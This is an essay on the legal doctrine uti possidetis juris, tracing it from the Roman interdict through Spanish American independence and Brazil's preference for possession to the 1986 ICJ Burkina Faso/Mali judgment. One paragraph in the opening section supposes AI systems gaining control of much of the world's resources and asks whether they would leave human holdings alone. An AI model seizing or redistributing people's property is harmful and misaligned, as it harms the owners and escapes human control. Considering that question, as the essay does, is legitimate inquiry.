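# Uti possidetis juris: why new states kept inherited boundaries, and whether AI systems might keep human holdings

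## What the rule says and how it differs from its relatives

On 1 January 1993 the Czech Republic and Slovakia replaced Czechoslovakia. A treaty of 29 October 1992 made the administrative border between the Czech and Slovak parts of the old federation the boundary between the new states. In *Peoples, Territorialism and Boundaries* (1997), Malcolm Shaw treats this as a recent instance of a much older practice, which lawyers call *uti possidetis juris*.

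Uti possidetis juris is the rule that a new state's frontiers are the administrative boundaries its territory legally had at independence. An administrative boundary divides provinces, colonies or republics under one sovereign. Officials draw such boundaries to organise courts, tax districts or military commands, and a central government can often move them by its own law. A frontier separates two states, and neither may move it alone. At independence, the rule turns the administrative boundary into an international frontier without changing its location.

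The Czechs and Slovaks agreed on their border, so their case shows the rule's result better than its legal force. The rule matters most where neighbours disagree. Shaw describes it as a presumption of law about what passes from the old sovereign to the new one, under which the old line stands unless the parties agree on another. The rule is needed only for internal lines. Czechoslovakia's outer frontiers, which went back to the peace treaties of 1919, were already international, and they continued under a general rule that a frontier between states survives the replacement of one of them.

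### The Roman interdict

The Latin comes from Roman private law, where *uti possidetis* ("as you possess") was the name of an interdict, an order from the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice. When two people claimed the same house or piece of land, the praetor forbade both of them to use force against whichever one possessed it. The second-century jurist Gaius explains in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law* that the interdict served to settle who would be the plaintiff and who the defendant in a suit over ownership. The possessor became the defendant, so his opponent had to prove ownership. If the proof failed, the possessor kept possession.

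After the praetor gave his order, the parties might still disagree about who was in possession. If so, they made a formal wager on which of them had broken the order, and a judge decided it. A man could also possess through others, so a landlord whose tenant worked the farm still counted as its possessor.

The praetor did not protect a possessor who had obtained the land from his opponent by force, by stealth, or with permission that the opponent could withdraw at will. He compared only the two litigants, so obtaining the land from someone else in one of these ways did not count against the possessor. Suppose Titius holds a farm and Seius claims it. If Titius got the farm by driving Seius off, Seius wins the interdict. If Titius drove off a third man, Titius still wins against Seius, and the third man has to bring his own complaint.

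Bartoš (1997), in *Uti Possidetis. Quo Vadis?*, likens the interdict to adverse possession, the common-law doctrine by which long occupation can become ownership. The comparison seems to go too far, because on Gaius's account the interdict left ownership undecided and gave the winner only the easier side of a later lawsuit.

Historians have never agreed on whether the praetor issued the interdict to protect the better right or just to stop a fight, according to the American jurist John Bassett Moore (1913). He discusses the question in *Costa Rica-Panama Arbitration Memorandum on Uti Possidetis*, which he wrote for a boundary dispute. One widely held view is that the interdict began as protection for occupants of public land, who had no original title and could not have sued as owners. The same uncertainty about whether the aim is justice or peace exists in international law.

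### Two changes in international law

Writers on international law borrowed the phrase but dropped its Roman limits. The nineteenth-century jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli objected that the Roman order concerned private possession and was provisional, while states were applying the phrase to sovereignty and treating the result as final. Moore thought both distinctions were sound but kept the phrase because its literal meaning fitted what states were doing.

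In its wartime sense, uti possidetis was a rule for interpreting peace treaties. In the words of Henry Wheaton's textbook, which Moore quotes, a treaty of peace "leaves everything in the state in which it found it" unless it provides otherwise. During the war, a conqueror had only the use of an occupied province, and the old sovereign's title was suspended. If the treaty did not mention the province, the old sovereign lost that title and the conqueror kept the land permanently. Negotiators who wanted to restore the prewar position had to write that into the treaty.

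This reversed the Roman exception for force, under which someone who had seized land from his opponent lost the interdict. A state whose army had seized a province from its enemy kept it. Moore attributed the difference to the lack of a praetor above states and to the law of the time, which permitted conquest. He still called the principle a rule of peace because it gave both sides a date from which to count their rights and spared them a return to older quarrels. He has a point, but such a rule also rewards whoever seizes the most before that date.

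Spain and Portugal reached a similar result without a war. In 1494 they had agreed to divide their discoveries along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Nobody could say where the line ran, because the two crowns could not agree on the length of a league or of a degree. Wherever they put it, either Portugal would lose part of Brazil or Spain would lose the Philippines. In the 1750 Treaty of Madrid they abandoned the line, and each kept what it held, apart from some exchanges. Brazil later pressed the same idea on its neighbours in a version called *uti possidetis de facto*, under which territory belongs to whoever actually occupies it.

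The second change came after 1810, when the Spanish American republics added the word *juris*, "of right", to the phrase. The International Court of Justice (1986) explained, in a case between Burkina Faso and Mali, that the principle in this form ranks legal title above effective possession. The phrase had once protected whoever occupied the land, but it could now justify removing an occupant who lacked title. A republic could also hold a forest that its officials had never entered, if the Spanish Crown had assigned the forest to a province that became part of that republic. Bartoš calls this a convenient legal fiction of constructive possession.

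### Title, administration and dates

*Legal title* is the source or proof of a right to territory, such as a decree or treaty, whether or not the holder occupies the land. A new state can take over the title its predecessor had. The International Court of Justice restated this in *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), a case partly about three islets. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *A Commentary on the Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands*, the judges found that Spain had acted as sovereign over the islets continuously and without challenge, and that its title passed to Equatorial Guinea at independence. Spain's title therefore rested on conduct, so a legal title does not have to come from a written document.

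Equatorial Guinea did not invoke uti possidetis juris in its final submissions, and the International Court of Justice left open whether the principle could itself count as a legal title under the agreement that brought the case to court. Succession to a title and uti possidetis juris often lead to the same boundary, but they are separate arguments, and a state can win on one without pleading the other.

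*Effectivités* are acts of actual administration, such as taxing or policing, that a state offers as evidence of who held a territory. James Crawford (2019) writes in *Acquisition and transfer of territorial sovereignty* that title prevails over possession, but that possession under a claim of right matters where the title is unclear. He points out that states have no land registry, which helps to explain why lawyers in these cases spend so much time on who collected taxes where. The acts of colonial officials help to show where the old line ran, while the new state's later acts can at most support a conclusion about the line.

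Judges fix the boundary as it stood on the *critical date*, normally the date of independence. A party cannot improve its position by later acts, though these may help show what the situation was on that date. The choice of date can decide whether the rule applies at all. For Eritrea, Bartoš lists four candidates: 1941, when the British drove out the Italians; 1947, when Italy renounced its rights; 1952, when Eritrea entered a federation with Ethiopia; and 1962, when Ethiopia annexed it. Before 1952, Eritrea was a distinct territory with its own boundary to inherit. The choice of date is also a problem for the Baltic states, whose boundaries as Soviet republics in 1991 differed from those they had before the Soviet annexation of 1940.

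*Terra nullius* is land that belongs to no state and that a state can therefore acquire by occupying it. The word *juris* was partly a defence against such claims, because a European power could not land on an empty coast and claim it if every stretch of Spanish America already lay in some province. Crawford considers the category obsolete because no vacant land remains and because colonising powers had stretched the term to cover inhabited places. In the Western Sahara case, the International Court of Justice found that the territory was not *terra nullius* when Spain arrived, because its inhabitants had a political organisation and chiefs who could represent them.

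### One valley under five rules

An invented example helps distinguish uti possidetis juris from the principles usually discussed alongside it. A federation has two provinces, Northmark and Southmark. An 1890 decree sets the boundary between them along a river, which leaves a valley on the north bank in Northmark. Over the following decades, Southmark's officials start policing and taxing the valley, without ever getting federal approval. By the time the federation dissolves, most people in the valley would prefer to belong to Southmark. Both provinces become independent states, and a year later Southmark sends soldiers to secure control of the valley.

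| Rule | What it settles | Who gets the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Uti possidetis juris | Where the frontier runs at independence | Northmark, under the decree |
| Uti possidetis de facto | Where the frontier runs at independence | Southmark, whose officials run the place |
| Territorial integrity | Whether others may take or divide a state's land by force | No answer until someone shows where the frontier runs |
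| Ban on conquest | Whether seizure by force gives title | Whoever had title before the soldiers came |
| Self-determination | Who decides a people's political status | Whichever state the valley's people choose, if they vote separately |

*Territorial integrity* is a state's right not to have its territory taken or divided by force. It cannot settle a boundary dispute, though politicians often invoke it as if it could. On the first day of independence, both governments could appeal to it in good faith, Northmark against foreign police in a valley it considered its own, and Southmark against a neighbour's claim to people it considered its taxpayers. Some other rule has to locate the frontier first. According to Shaw, uti possidetis supplies the line during the transition to independence, and territorial integrity then protects the state inside that line.

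The ban on conquest prevents a state from gaining title to territory by force. Suppose Northmark's government loses the fighting and signs the valley away to Southmark. Until 1928, as Crawford notes, international law accepted treaties that one side had signed under coercion, and under the older wartime sense of uti possidetis, Southmark could have kept the valley without the signature. Modern law treats a coerced treaty as invalid, so Southmark would gain no title either way. But the ban only restores the legal position from before the invasion, so it doesn't give Northmark a title it lacked then.

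*Self-determination* is the right of a people to decide its political status, but it is hard to say who the people are, and the choice of voting unit largely determines the result. If the valley votes by itself, it goes to Southmark. If all of Northmark votes, the valley's voters are a minority, and the valley probably stays. The United Nations has used both approaches. In the British Cameroons it allowed the north and the south to vote separately, and the north joined Nigeria while the south joined Cameroon. In British Togoland it treated the whole territory as one unit. The majority favoured union with the Gold Coast, which became Ghana in 1957, and the southern part joined too, although it had voted against.

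During decolonisation, the unit entitled to self-determination was normally the colony as its rulers had defined it. This made self-determination easier to reconcile with uti possidetis, because the inherited boundary also determined which people had the right to choose. It does little for a group on the wrong side of that boundary, like the people of the valley. Frank Wooldridge considers the doctrine an excellent illustration of the unresolved tension between self-determination and states' claim to keep their territory whole.

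None of this makes a boundary permanent. Northmark may sell the valley, trade it, or agree to let its people vote. The arbitration commission that advised on the break-up of Yugoslavia expressly made an exception for cases where the states concerned agree otherwise. One government cannot remove the line alone, even by ending the treaty that created it. The International Court of Justice held in a case between Libya and Chad that a boundary set by treaty outlasts the treaty. A change requires the consent of both states, but not of the valley's inhabitants, unless their own government gives them a veto.

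### Three cases and a question about AI

Lawyers use one Latin name for the rule's three main applications, although they were not quite the same. After 1810, the Spanish American republics used the rule to claim everything the Crown had assigned to their provinces, including land that no one had surveyed. In 1964, the members of the Organization of African Unity, the association of independent African states, pledged to respect the borders they had at independence. In 1991–92, a commission under the French judge Robert Badinter extended the rule to Yugoslavia, where the lines divided the republics of a federation.

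The experience of new states bears on whether AI systems would leave human *holdings* alone if they came to control a large share of the world's resources and had to deal with one another. Holdings here means what people, firms and states own or control at that time. The argument that AI systems would leave them alone resembles one for keeping old provincial lines, which is that everyone can already see the existing allocation, and rivals who set it aside must fight over what replaces it. One difficulty is that uti possidetis juris, by definition, settles which state a territory belongs to but not who owns the farms in it, so a government can keep an inherited frontier exactly while redistributing every field on its own side.

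## Spanish America after 1810: a right to boundaries nobody had drawn

Before 1810 the Spanish Crown governed its American possessions through four viceroyalties and seven captaincies-general. Viceroys, who stood in for the king, ran the largest territories. Captains-general ran smaller ones and commanded the troops there. *Audiencia* meant both a high court and the district it served. An audiencia district governed by the court's president, such as Quito, was a presidency. From the 1780s the Crown added *intendancies*, provinces under officials responsible for revenue and general administration.

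The table follows Moore's list of units and successor states. It leaves out the Caribbean captaincies-general of Cuba, Puerto Rico and Santo Domingo.

| Colonial unit | States that came out of it | Year from which they counted independence |
|---|---|---|
| Viceroyalty of New Spain and captaincy-general of Yucatán | Mexico | 1810 or 1821 |
| Viceroyalty of New Granada, also called Santa Fe | Colombia, Ecuador, much later Panama | 1810 |
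| Captaincy-general of Venezuela | Venezuela | 1810 |
| Viceroyalty of Peru | Peru | 1824 |
| Viceroyalty of Buenos Aires | Argentina, Bolivia, Paraguay, Uruguay | 1810 |
| Captaincy-general of Chile | Chile | 1810 |
| Captaincy-general of Guatemala | Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua, Costa Rica | 1821 |

Only Venezuela, Peru and Chile each took over one whole unit. The states that succeeded Buenos Aires and Guatemala had to base their claims on smaller units within them, so Bolivia claimed the district of the audiencia of Charcas, much as Ecuador claimed the presidency of Quito. Uti possidetis juris does not determine which size of unit becomes a state. Wars and congresses settled that, and lawyers then applied the rule to the states that resulted.

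The colonial units also overlapped. Gutiérrez Baylón, in *La explicación de la fecha del Bicentenario ante el Derecho Internacional*, quotes a 1992 judgment in which the International Court of Justice conceded that military commands in Central America did not necessarily cover the same territory as civil provinces. Civil districts were supposed to follow church districts, but adjusting them often took time. Lois (2019) writes in *From the colonial borders of the Hispanic Empire in America* that Spaniards lived in scattered towns joined by the royal road, and that a limit was more often a zone than a line. Moore found that when the wars of independence ended, the new states had not agreed on and defined a single boundary, let alone marked one.

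### What the governments signed

The earliest guarantee of territory went to provinces rather than to the nation. On 27 November 1811, delegates of five provinces of New Granada signed a federal compact at Bogotá that reserved to each province sovereignty in its own affairs and guaranteed the integrity of its territory.

Other constitutions of those years were just as local. *Uti possidetis, ita domini eritis* (Lorente Sariñena 2016) describes one that Popayán adopted in 1814, which lists the province's towns and gives the "barbarian Andaquíes nations" as its eastern limit. In 1812 the drafters at Cartagena complained that the Crown had awarded some islands in the Magdalena River to a neighbouring province without knowing the facts, and they wanted a general congress to reconsider. Their request was close to the opposite of uti possidetis juris, under which the Crown's award would have settled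 the matter.

The larger units came back in December 1819, when a congress at Angostura united Venezuela and New Granada as the Republic of Colombia. Its law gave the republic the territory of the old captaincy-general and the old viceroyalty, and postponed fixing the exact boundaries until circumstances improved. Ramos Acevedo, in *El "Uti Possidetis" un principio americano y no europeo*, which defends Colombia's claims against Nicaragua, treats this law as the first statement of the uti possidetis juris of 1810. The articles he quotes contain neither the phrase nor the year, though the idea is recognisable. The legislators defined a state by naming colonial units whose exact boundaries they could not have identified. Mexico and the Central American federation did much the same in their constitutions of 1824, and Honduras defined itself by its bishopric in 1826.

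Pedro Gual, Colombia's foreign secretary, gave the principle its name and date in a report to his congress on 17 April 1823. The report described the articles Colombia had proposed for an American confederation, whose members would guarantee one another's territory. To make the guarantee effective, they would adopt "the uti possidetis of 1810", following the demarcation of each viceroyalty or captaincy-general that had become a sovereign state. A state cannot guarantee its neighbour's land without knowing which land that is. Moore's English text of the report lacks the word *juris*, while Ramos Acevedo prints the passage with it, but in both versions Gual's reference to the colonial demarcation points to legal title.

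Colombia had trouble getting other governments to accept uti possidetis juris in treaties. Its 1822 treaty with Peru postponed the boundary question. On 15 March 1825 it made a treaty with the Central American federation. By Ramos Acevedo's account, Gual showed the federation's envoy, Pedro Molina, a royal order of 1803 attaching the Mosquito Coast to New Granada, then suggested settling limits by the uti possidetis juris of 1810, "o como se quiera" ("or however you like"). Molina was evidently not persuaded, because the phrase stayed out of the treaty.

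The treaty they did sign is ambiguous. In article 5, each side guaranteed the other's territory, as it had stood before the war of independence, against Spain. In article 7, they promised to respect their boundaries "as they exist at present" until they made a special agreement. After fifteen years of upheaval, those could be two different lines. The Central American congress then inserted the word "naturally" into article 5, which Moore takes as a reference to natural landmarks. José Manuel Restrepo, by then Colombia's foreign secretary, complained in 1827 that the change would prevent exact observance of the treaty, but the Colombian congress let it stand.

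The next opportunity came in June 1826, when delegates from Colombia, Central America, Peru and Mexico met at the congress of Panama. In article 21 of their treaty of union, they agreed to defend the integrity of their territories and oppose unauthorised colonial settlement. Under article 22, a Central American proposal, they would guarantee one another's territory once special conventions between neighbours had fixed the boundaries. This reversed Gual's plan, which was to adopt a rule for locating boundaries so that the guarantee could begin at once. Ramos Acevedo reads the two articles as confirming the uti possidetis juris of 1810, but that is hard to reconcile with their wording. In any case, only Colombia approved the Panama treaties, and only in part.

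Even Colombia's officials did not treat inherited lines as fixed. In January 1826 its foreign secretary, José Rafael Revenga, told congress that his negotiators were seeking "the most convenient, clear and natural frontiers" with Peru. Speaking of boundaries generally, he said the country had enough land for many generations and should mainly try to prevent future disputes.

Colombia and Peru came closer to the rule only after fighting a war. In article 5 of their treaty of 22 September 1829, they recognised the boundaries of the old viceroyalties before independence as their own, and agreed to swap small pieces of land to get a clearer line. This is uti possidetis juris in substance, though the negotiators did not name the principle or say which year's boundaries applied.

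The most important text came from Lima, where Bolivia, Chile, Ecuador, New Granada (as Colombia was then called) and Peru met in December 1847. They were alarmed by an expedition that General Juan José Flores was organising in Spain to retake power in Ecuador. New Granada proposed that they recognise the uti possidetis of 1810 as a principle "founded in perfect right". Peru's delegate had instructions to ask instead for 1824, the year the battle of Ayacucho ended the war of independence.

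Most delegates answered that the battle had created no new right to territory, and that a republic could rely only on the Spanish government's orders in force when independence was declared and on treaties made since. The Peruvian delegate asked for time to consult his government and came back in January with new wording. In article 7 of the treaty, signed on 8 February 1848, the republics declared a perfect right to the boundaries that existed when their respective viceroyalties, captaincies-general or presidencies became independent. They set no general date and kept 1810 only in a clause about states that had split up afterwards. Commissioners were to mark unclear boundaries along watersheds and rivers where they could, exchanging land as needed, and disputes would go to arbitration.

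Kohen's *La contribución de América Latina al desarrollo progresivo del Derecho Internacional* quotes an article of the same treaty in which the republics also refused to recognise the right of any foreign nation or indigenous tribe to dispute their dominion. Popayán had given the indigenous Andaquíes more recognition in 1814, when it described them as neighbours.

Argentina and Chile finally wrote the 1810 date into a bilateral treaty in 1855. They recognised the limits they had possessed when they separated from Spain that year, and agreed to discuss disputed stretches later, peacefully, with arbitration if that failed. Larger meetings of states turned to defence. The treaties of 1856 barred signatories from ceding land to outsiders but allowed them to cede it to one another. At a second Lima congress, which ended in January 1865 during a conflict between Peru and Spain over the Chincha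 Islands, the participating states promised to defend one another against aggression, including by a fellow signatory.

### A founding principle or a late one

According to the account most international lawyers learned, the republics adopted the rule when they became independent. The Chilean diplomat Alejandro Álvarez, the best-known early exponent of this account, maintained in *Latin America and International Law* (1909) that all the states had recognised the uti possidetis of 1810 in fact and that the Lima congress had proclaimed it.

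On this account the rule served both to set the boundaries between the republics and to put Europe on notice that no *terra nullius* was left between them. The second purpose was somewhat urgent because Spain had never occupied large parts of what it claimed, and European lawyers had no settled test for when land counted as ownerless. Kohen lists what followed: Britain took the Falkland Islands in the 1830s, the American adventurer William Walker tried to seize territory in Central America, and Spain reoccupied the Dominican Republic in 1861. If empty land had been open to the first occupier, the republics would have lost a good deal of it.

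Kohen also thinks that the alternatives were worse. Governments can disagree about where even a "natural" frontier runs, as Argentina and Chile later did over whether theirs followed the highest peaks or the watershed. A rule of actual occupation would have rewarded whoever moved fastest. Critics have suggested that neighbours should have negotiated instead, and he answers that negotiators still need a starting point. These are good reasons for having the rule, but they don't establish when governments accepted it. Kohen says that he is describing the states' legal ideas and leaving aside how far they applied or broke them.

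Moore reviewed the treaties and concluded that the early ones do not expressly mention uti possidetis and that its practical effect was much smaller than advocates had claimed. He also concluded that the governments never agreed on the date for determining the inherited boundaries, and that they began to write a date into treaties only years later, when wars had raised the prospect of conquest and they wanted a principle they could accuse an aggressor of violating.

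Moore was not a neutral historian. He wrote his memorandum for the arbitration between Costa Rica and Panama, which had inherited Colombia's side of the dispute. In an earlier round before the President of France, Colombia's lawyers had based their case on the uti possidetis juris of 1810, so a narrower rule would weaken Colombia's position. They argued that only royal laws of the kind collected in the *Recopilación*, the Crown's code for the Indies, could prove a boundary, which would have excluded governors' commissions, official reports and long occupation as evidence. Moore called this thesis fantastic and objected that it would leave most of Spanish America with no basis for fixing limits.

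Still, he quotes the documents at length, and they support him on the name and the date. His third conclusion needs qualifying. Gual proposed the rule, with its year, in 1823, before the republics had begun taking land from one another. But this was one government's proposal, and the others held back until a war in 1829 and an invasion scare in 1847 gave them a reason to want it. The standard account seems right about the rule's purpose but wrong that the republics agreed on it from the start. Early agreement would also have suited Álvarez's larger aim. *Alejandro Álvarez's Latin American Law* (2007) treats his article as a case for a separate American international law that would include the United States, and a principle shared by every republic from its first day would have been good evidence for one.

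Governments also kept using other tests when these suited them better. In a preliminary agreement of 1882, Guatemala and Mexico used actual possession as the general basis for their boundary. Argentina and Paraguay agreed in 1852 to fix their boundaries by direct negotiation and mentioned no rule for locating them.

### Four possible dates

A later date takes into account whatever happened in the meantime, which between 1810 and 1824 included fourteen years of war. Central Americans could not argue very convincingly for 1810, since they declared independence on 15 September 1821. Costa Rica added a further date in its 1848 constitution, which referred to "the uti possidetis of 1826", the year the 1825 treaty with Colombia took effect.

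Governments sometimes changed the date they relied on. Peru had insisted on 1824 at Lima, but by about 1853 it was invoking 1810. It did so again near the end of the War of the Pacific, when its representative joined those of other republics in a protocol at Caracas rejecting the right of conquest.

Gutiérrez Baylón explains that the earliest year was attractive because a republic that backdated its sovereignty to 1810 could cancel any foreign occupation that took place before it controlled its own territory. Mexico, for example, began its rebellion in 1810 but became independent only in 1821. He also objects to using 1821 for Central America, because the provinces joined the Mexican Empire soon after leaving Spain, which in his view makes Mexico the predecessor whose law should count. The objection would change a boundary only if Mexico had moved one during that brief union. Lorente Sariñena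 raises a similar difficulty about 1810. Much of Spanish America was still under the Crown then, and the Spanish constitution of 1812 brought a major territorial reform where it applied. Counting from 1810 ignores that reform.

### Jurisdictions turned into territory

In her main criticism, Lorente Sariñena doubts that the Crown had boundaries of the kind a state could inherit. This is a more basic objection than Moore's doubt that the republics had agreed to inherit them.

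Her argument starts with the Spanish monarchy, under which a court, a governor, a bishop and a military commander each held *jurisdiction*, a right to judge or command in certain matters. Several could hold it over the same place. Their quarrels were a normal part of government, and multiplied in the eighteenth century as more bodies gained special legal privileges. The idea of a state with one authority over one continuous territory came later. She cites the German jurist Georg Jellinek, who found no definition of the state that mentioned territory before that of the nineteenth-century writer Johann Ludwig Klüber.

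Applying the old jurisdictions literally produces absurd results. The captaincy-general of Cuba had jurisdiction over part of the coast of what is now Honduras, because only Havana could control those waters. A strict application of uti possidetis juris would extend Cuba's territorial sea to the Honduran shore. Colombia has relied for over a century on the 1803 order that Gual showed to Molina, which made the Mosquito Coast and the San Andrés islands "dependent" on New Granada. Lorente Sariñena points out that nobody in the dispute seems to have asked what an official in 1803 meant by "dependent".

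She concludes that lawyers create a history of the territory and project it onto the land, rather than finding the old boundary in the documents. The International Court of Justice has moved partly towards this view. In the 1992 judgment, it called uti possidetis juris "essentially a retrospective principle" that turned limits meant for other purposes into international boundaries.

The criticism defeats any claim that the rule simply restores existing boundaries. It is less effective against the more modest defence that governments needed boundaries and could agree to treat colonial papers as if they had set them. Lorente Sariñena leaves room for that defence, since she does not deny that the rule may have helped to keep the peace.

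### Two claims to Quijos and Canelos

Quijos and Canelos lie in the forest east of Quito. In the 1850s Ecuador pledged land to its British creditors, and Peru objected because it claimed the land. When the two governments negotiated a treaty at Guayaquil in January 1860, Peru's representative produced a set of documents, the most important of which was a royal decree of 15 July 1802.

Peru argued that Ecuador had inherited the treaty of 1829 from Colombia, and that the treaty set the boundary at the limits of the old viceroyalties. It took those limits to be whatever the Crown had last ordered before independence. It read the decree of 1802 as such an order, one that put the two districts under the viceroyalty of Peru.

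Ecuador could accept the first two steps and still claim the land. Its constitution of 1852 defined the country as the provinces of the old presidency of Quito. Philip II had created the audiencia there by a decree of 1563, which Lorente Sariñena quotes. The decree expressly included "Canela and Quixos" in the district, along with any other towns that might be discovered in that direction. The Crown repeated the provision in its code of 1680. The 1563 decree set the district's eastern limit at provinces not yet pacified or discovered. So Ecuador had an old and explicit title to Canela and Quixos, but no boundary line beyond them.

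The outcome then depends on what the 1802 decree did to the earlier one. If it moved the whole government of the districts, Peru wins. If it moved only some powers, such as a military command or the supervision of missions, the land could have stayed with Quito for other purposes, and the rule has no test for which purpose decides sovereignty. Ecuador might also argue that an order nobody carried out changed nothing, a point the King of Spain later accepted in an award between Honduras and Nicaragua. Choosing another critical date would not help, because the 1802 decree predates all the candidates.

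In 1860 Ecuador's government acknowledged the value of Peru's documents and cancelled the grant to the creditors. It accepted the viceroyalties' limits "according to the Royal Decree" for the time being, but reserved two years in which to prove its own title. The dispute was still unsettled in 1887, when the parties referred it to the King of Spain without giving him any rule to decide by. He never made an award. Álvarez estimated the disputed area at about 240,000 square kilometres, roughly two-thirds of the territory Ecuador considered its own.

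### Why Brazil preferred possession

Brazil rejected arguments of this kind because the Spanish king's decrees had never bound Portugal and so could not set Brazil's boundaries. Only the treaties between the two crowns might have done so, above all the Treaty of San Ildefonso of 1777. Brazil's Spanish-speaking neighbours said this treaty was still in force at independence. Brazil replied that the war of 1801 between Spain and Portugal had ended it and that the peace signed at Badajoz that June had not revived it. In Brazil's view, with no treaty and no common sovereign, boundaries could rest only on actual possession.

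A rule based on possession also suited Brazil best, because it gave Brazil title to land that Portuguese settlers had occupied as they moved west past the line of 1494 over three centuries. The Baron of Rio Branco, Brazil's foreign minister, dismissed uti possidetis juris in 1909 as a failed invention of Spanish American diplomats who wanted to revive the 1777 treaty.

Brazilian negotiators nevertheless kept the Latin phrase, writing "uti possidetis", without *juris*, into treaties with Uruguay, Peru, Venezuela, Paraguay and Bolivia between 1851 and 1867. Peru signed in 1851, three years after declaring at Lima that boundaries followed the colonial units. The Uruguayan jurist Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga, whom Ramos Acevedo quotes, thought Brazil's use of the phrase was skilful diplomacy. In his view, the Spanish Americans felt committed because Brazil appeared to be accepting their formula,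 though it gave the words the opposite meaning.

Kohen thinks the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Brazil never denied that the Spanish American republics could use colonial divisions among themselves, and it agreed with them that South America contained no ownerless land. It relied on possession only because it believed no valid title existed.

Brazil's conduct elsewhere partly supports him, though it also looks opportunistic. In a dispute with Argentina, it told the President of the United States in 1894 that the war of 1801 had permanently annulled the 1777 treaty. In a dispute with Britain over the border of Guiana in 1903, it argued that the treaties of 1750 and 1777 remained perpetual in the north. When Britain occupied the uninhabited Atlantic island of Trindade in 1895, Brazil based its claim on a British Admiralty order rather than on possession. The order, issued in 1782,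 had told a British officer to hand the island back to Portugal.

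## How a court turns an administrative line into a frontier

Peru and Ecuador argued for decades over the effect of the decree of 1802, and no court ever ruled on it. When two states do take such a dispute to court, the judges need a method for turning colonial documents into a line on the ground. The clearest account of one comes from a West African case. In 1983 Mali and Upper Volta, which renamed itself Burkina Faso the following year, asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to settle the part of their frontier on which they had failed to agree. They also disagreed about the length of that part, which was about 480 kilometres by Burkina Faso's figures and about 275 by Mali's.

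A five-judge chamber of the ICJ, including one judge chosen by each government, decided *Frontier Dispute (Burkina Faso/Republic of Mali)* (1986). The two governments had agreed in writing that the settlement should rest on respect for frontiers inherited from colonisation, so the chamber did not need to prove that uti possidetis juris bound them. It still called uti possidetis a general principle that applies wherever a territory gains independence, and the Badinter Commission later applied that statement to Yugoslavia.

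Burkina Faso first argued that Mali's head of state had bound his country in 1975 to accept whatever an African mediation commission recommended. The commission never issued its report, and the judges found no binding promise, so they still had to determine where the colonial line ran.

### A photograph of 1960 that showed 1932

The judges began with the critical date. Burkina Faso proposed the dates of independence in 1960, 20 June for Mali and 5 August for itself. Mali preferred early 1959, when French officials last took part in organising the two territories. Both states conceded that the choice made no difference, because nobody had moved the boundary between those dates.

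Because of Upper Volta's history, the court then had to look back almost thirty years before independence. France created the colony on 1 March 1919 out of six *cercles*, or districts, of a larger colony. In September 1932 it abolished Upper Volta and divided the districts among Niger, the Ivory Coast and French Sudan, which later became Mali. A French law of 4 September 1947 restored Upper Volta with its boundaries of 5 September 1932. The frontier of 1960 was therefore the boundary of 1932, but much of the best evidence for it came from 1935, when Upper Volta did not exist. In that year one stretch of the old boundary lay between two colonies and another between two districts of French Sudan.

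International law applies to a new state from independence onwards and takes the territory as it then stands. The judges compared this to a "photograph of the territory". The rule freezes the title, they wrote, and "it stops the clock, but does not put back the hands". Neither state could therefore complain that France had been wrong to abolish Upper Volta or to restore it. The judges looked back to 1932 only because the law in force in 1960 referred to the boundaries of that year.

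### What French law was for

The old sovereign's law shows who could draw or move a boundary. In French West Africa, the government in Paris created and abolished colonies, the governor-general did the same for districts, and a lieutenant-governor dealt with the smaller units inside them. After 1946 only the French parliament could change the extent of a colony. This hierarchy helped the judges reject Burkina Faso's argument that the lieutenant-governor of French Sudan had accepted a line in 1935 by failing to protest. They pointed out that he had been answering his superior, so he was hardly free to refuse.

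The chamber used French law as evidence of the boundaries France had left behind, not as law binding on the two states. Mali contended that a 1927 order was void because the governor-general was mistaken about the position of the heights of N'Gouma, where the boundary between Upper Volta and Niger began. The judges declined to rule on whether the order was valid, because even a defective order could help show where French officials believed the boundary ran.

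### Orders without their maps

No document described the whole boundary. Besides the law of 1947, the judges relied mainly on four texts. An order of 1922 took the boundary past the pool of In Abao, and the order of 1927 took it to N'Gouma. In a letter of February 1935, the governor-general proposed a description of the line between French Sudan and Niger. Order 2728 AP of November 1935 defined the district of Mopti in French Sudan. Officials had attached maps to both 1935 texts, or said they had, but neither government could find them.

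There were many other maps, but they did not settle the matter. The judges held that a map proves a boundary by itself only when it forms part of an official act. Any other map can only support other evidence, and its weight depends on its accuracy and its makers' neutrality. The judges gave more weight to a map that the French national geographical institute (IGN) compiled in 1958–60. Its cartographers had tried to follow the legal texts, and where villages had moved or vanished, they had consulted district heads and village chiefs. The chamber decided to treat this map as decisive wherever other evidence was missing or too vague to give an exact line.

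The hardest document to interpret was order 2728 AP, which described a line leaving five villages "to the cercle of Mopti". Both states now claimed four of them. If the order moved the boundary, the law of 1947 had cancelled the change and the villages belonged to Burkina Faso. If it only described an existing boundary, they belonged to Mali. The maps gave Burkina Faso a good argument, since most put three of the villages on its side.

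The judges first presumed that the order described an existing boundary rather than changing it. An order of December 1934 had enlarged Mopti and provided for a later text stating its limits, and this seemed to be that text. Officials had also titled it a "delimitation", whereas they titled at least one order that transferred land a "territorial modification". The chamber then considered whether the maps or the drafts overturned the presumption, and decided that they did not. Mopti's administrator had warned in 1935 that the official maps were full of gaps and errors.

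This reasoning is careful, but much depends on the presumption it starts from. The judges had refused to place the burden of proof on either side, but once they adopted the presumption, Burkina Faso had to rebut it and Mali did not. The judges conceded that hardly any solution could have reconciled all the evidence.

### Four situations for acts of administration

Both states also relied on colonial *effectivités*, the acts by which French officials had actually governed the area. In paragraph 63 the judges distinguished four situations.

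If officials governed the land that the title assigned to their territory, their acts only confirm the title. If they governed land that the title assigned to another territory, as Southmark's officials did in the invented valley, the court follows the title. If no title exists, the judges must take the acts into account. If a title exists but does not show how far the land extends, the acts can be essential in showing how officials understood the title.

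Order 2728 AP left the village of Dionouga to the district of Mopti without saying where the village's land stopped. In 1972 local people told a joint commission that under French rule the villagers had done forced labour on the track running south for about ten kilometres, as far as a white stone, and that the people of Diguel, on the other side, had worked on about seven. Those distances add up to more than the thirteen kilometres between the villages, so Mali scaled them down and put the meeting point 7.65 kilometres from Dionouga. Late in the hearings, Burkina Faso suggested that officials had recruited the labour without regard to district limits, but it offered no evidence. The judges relied on the remembered division of the work but thought Mali's precision unnecessary, and they drew the frontier across the track roughly 7.5 kilometres from Dionouga.

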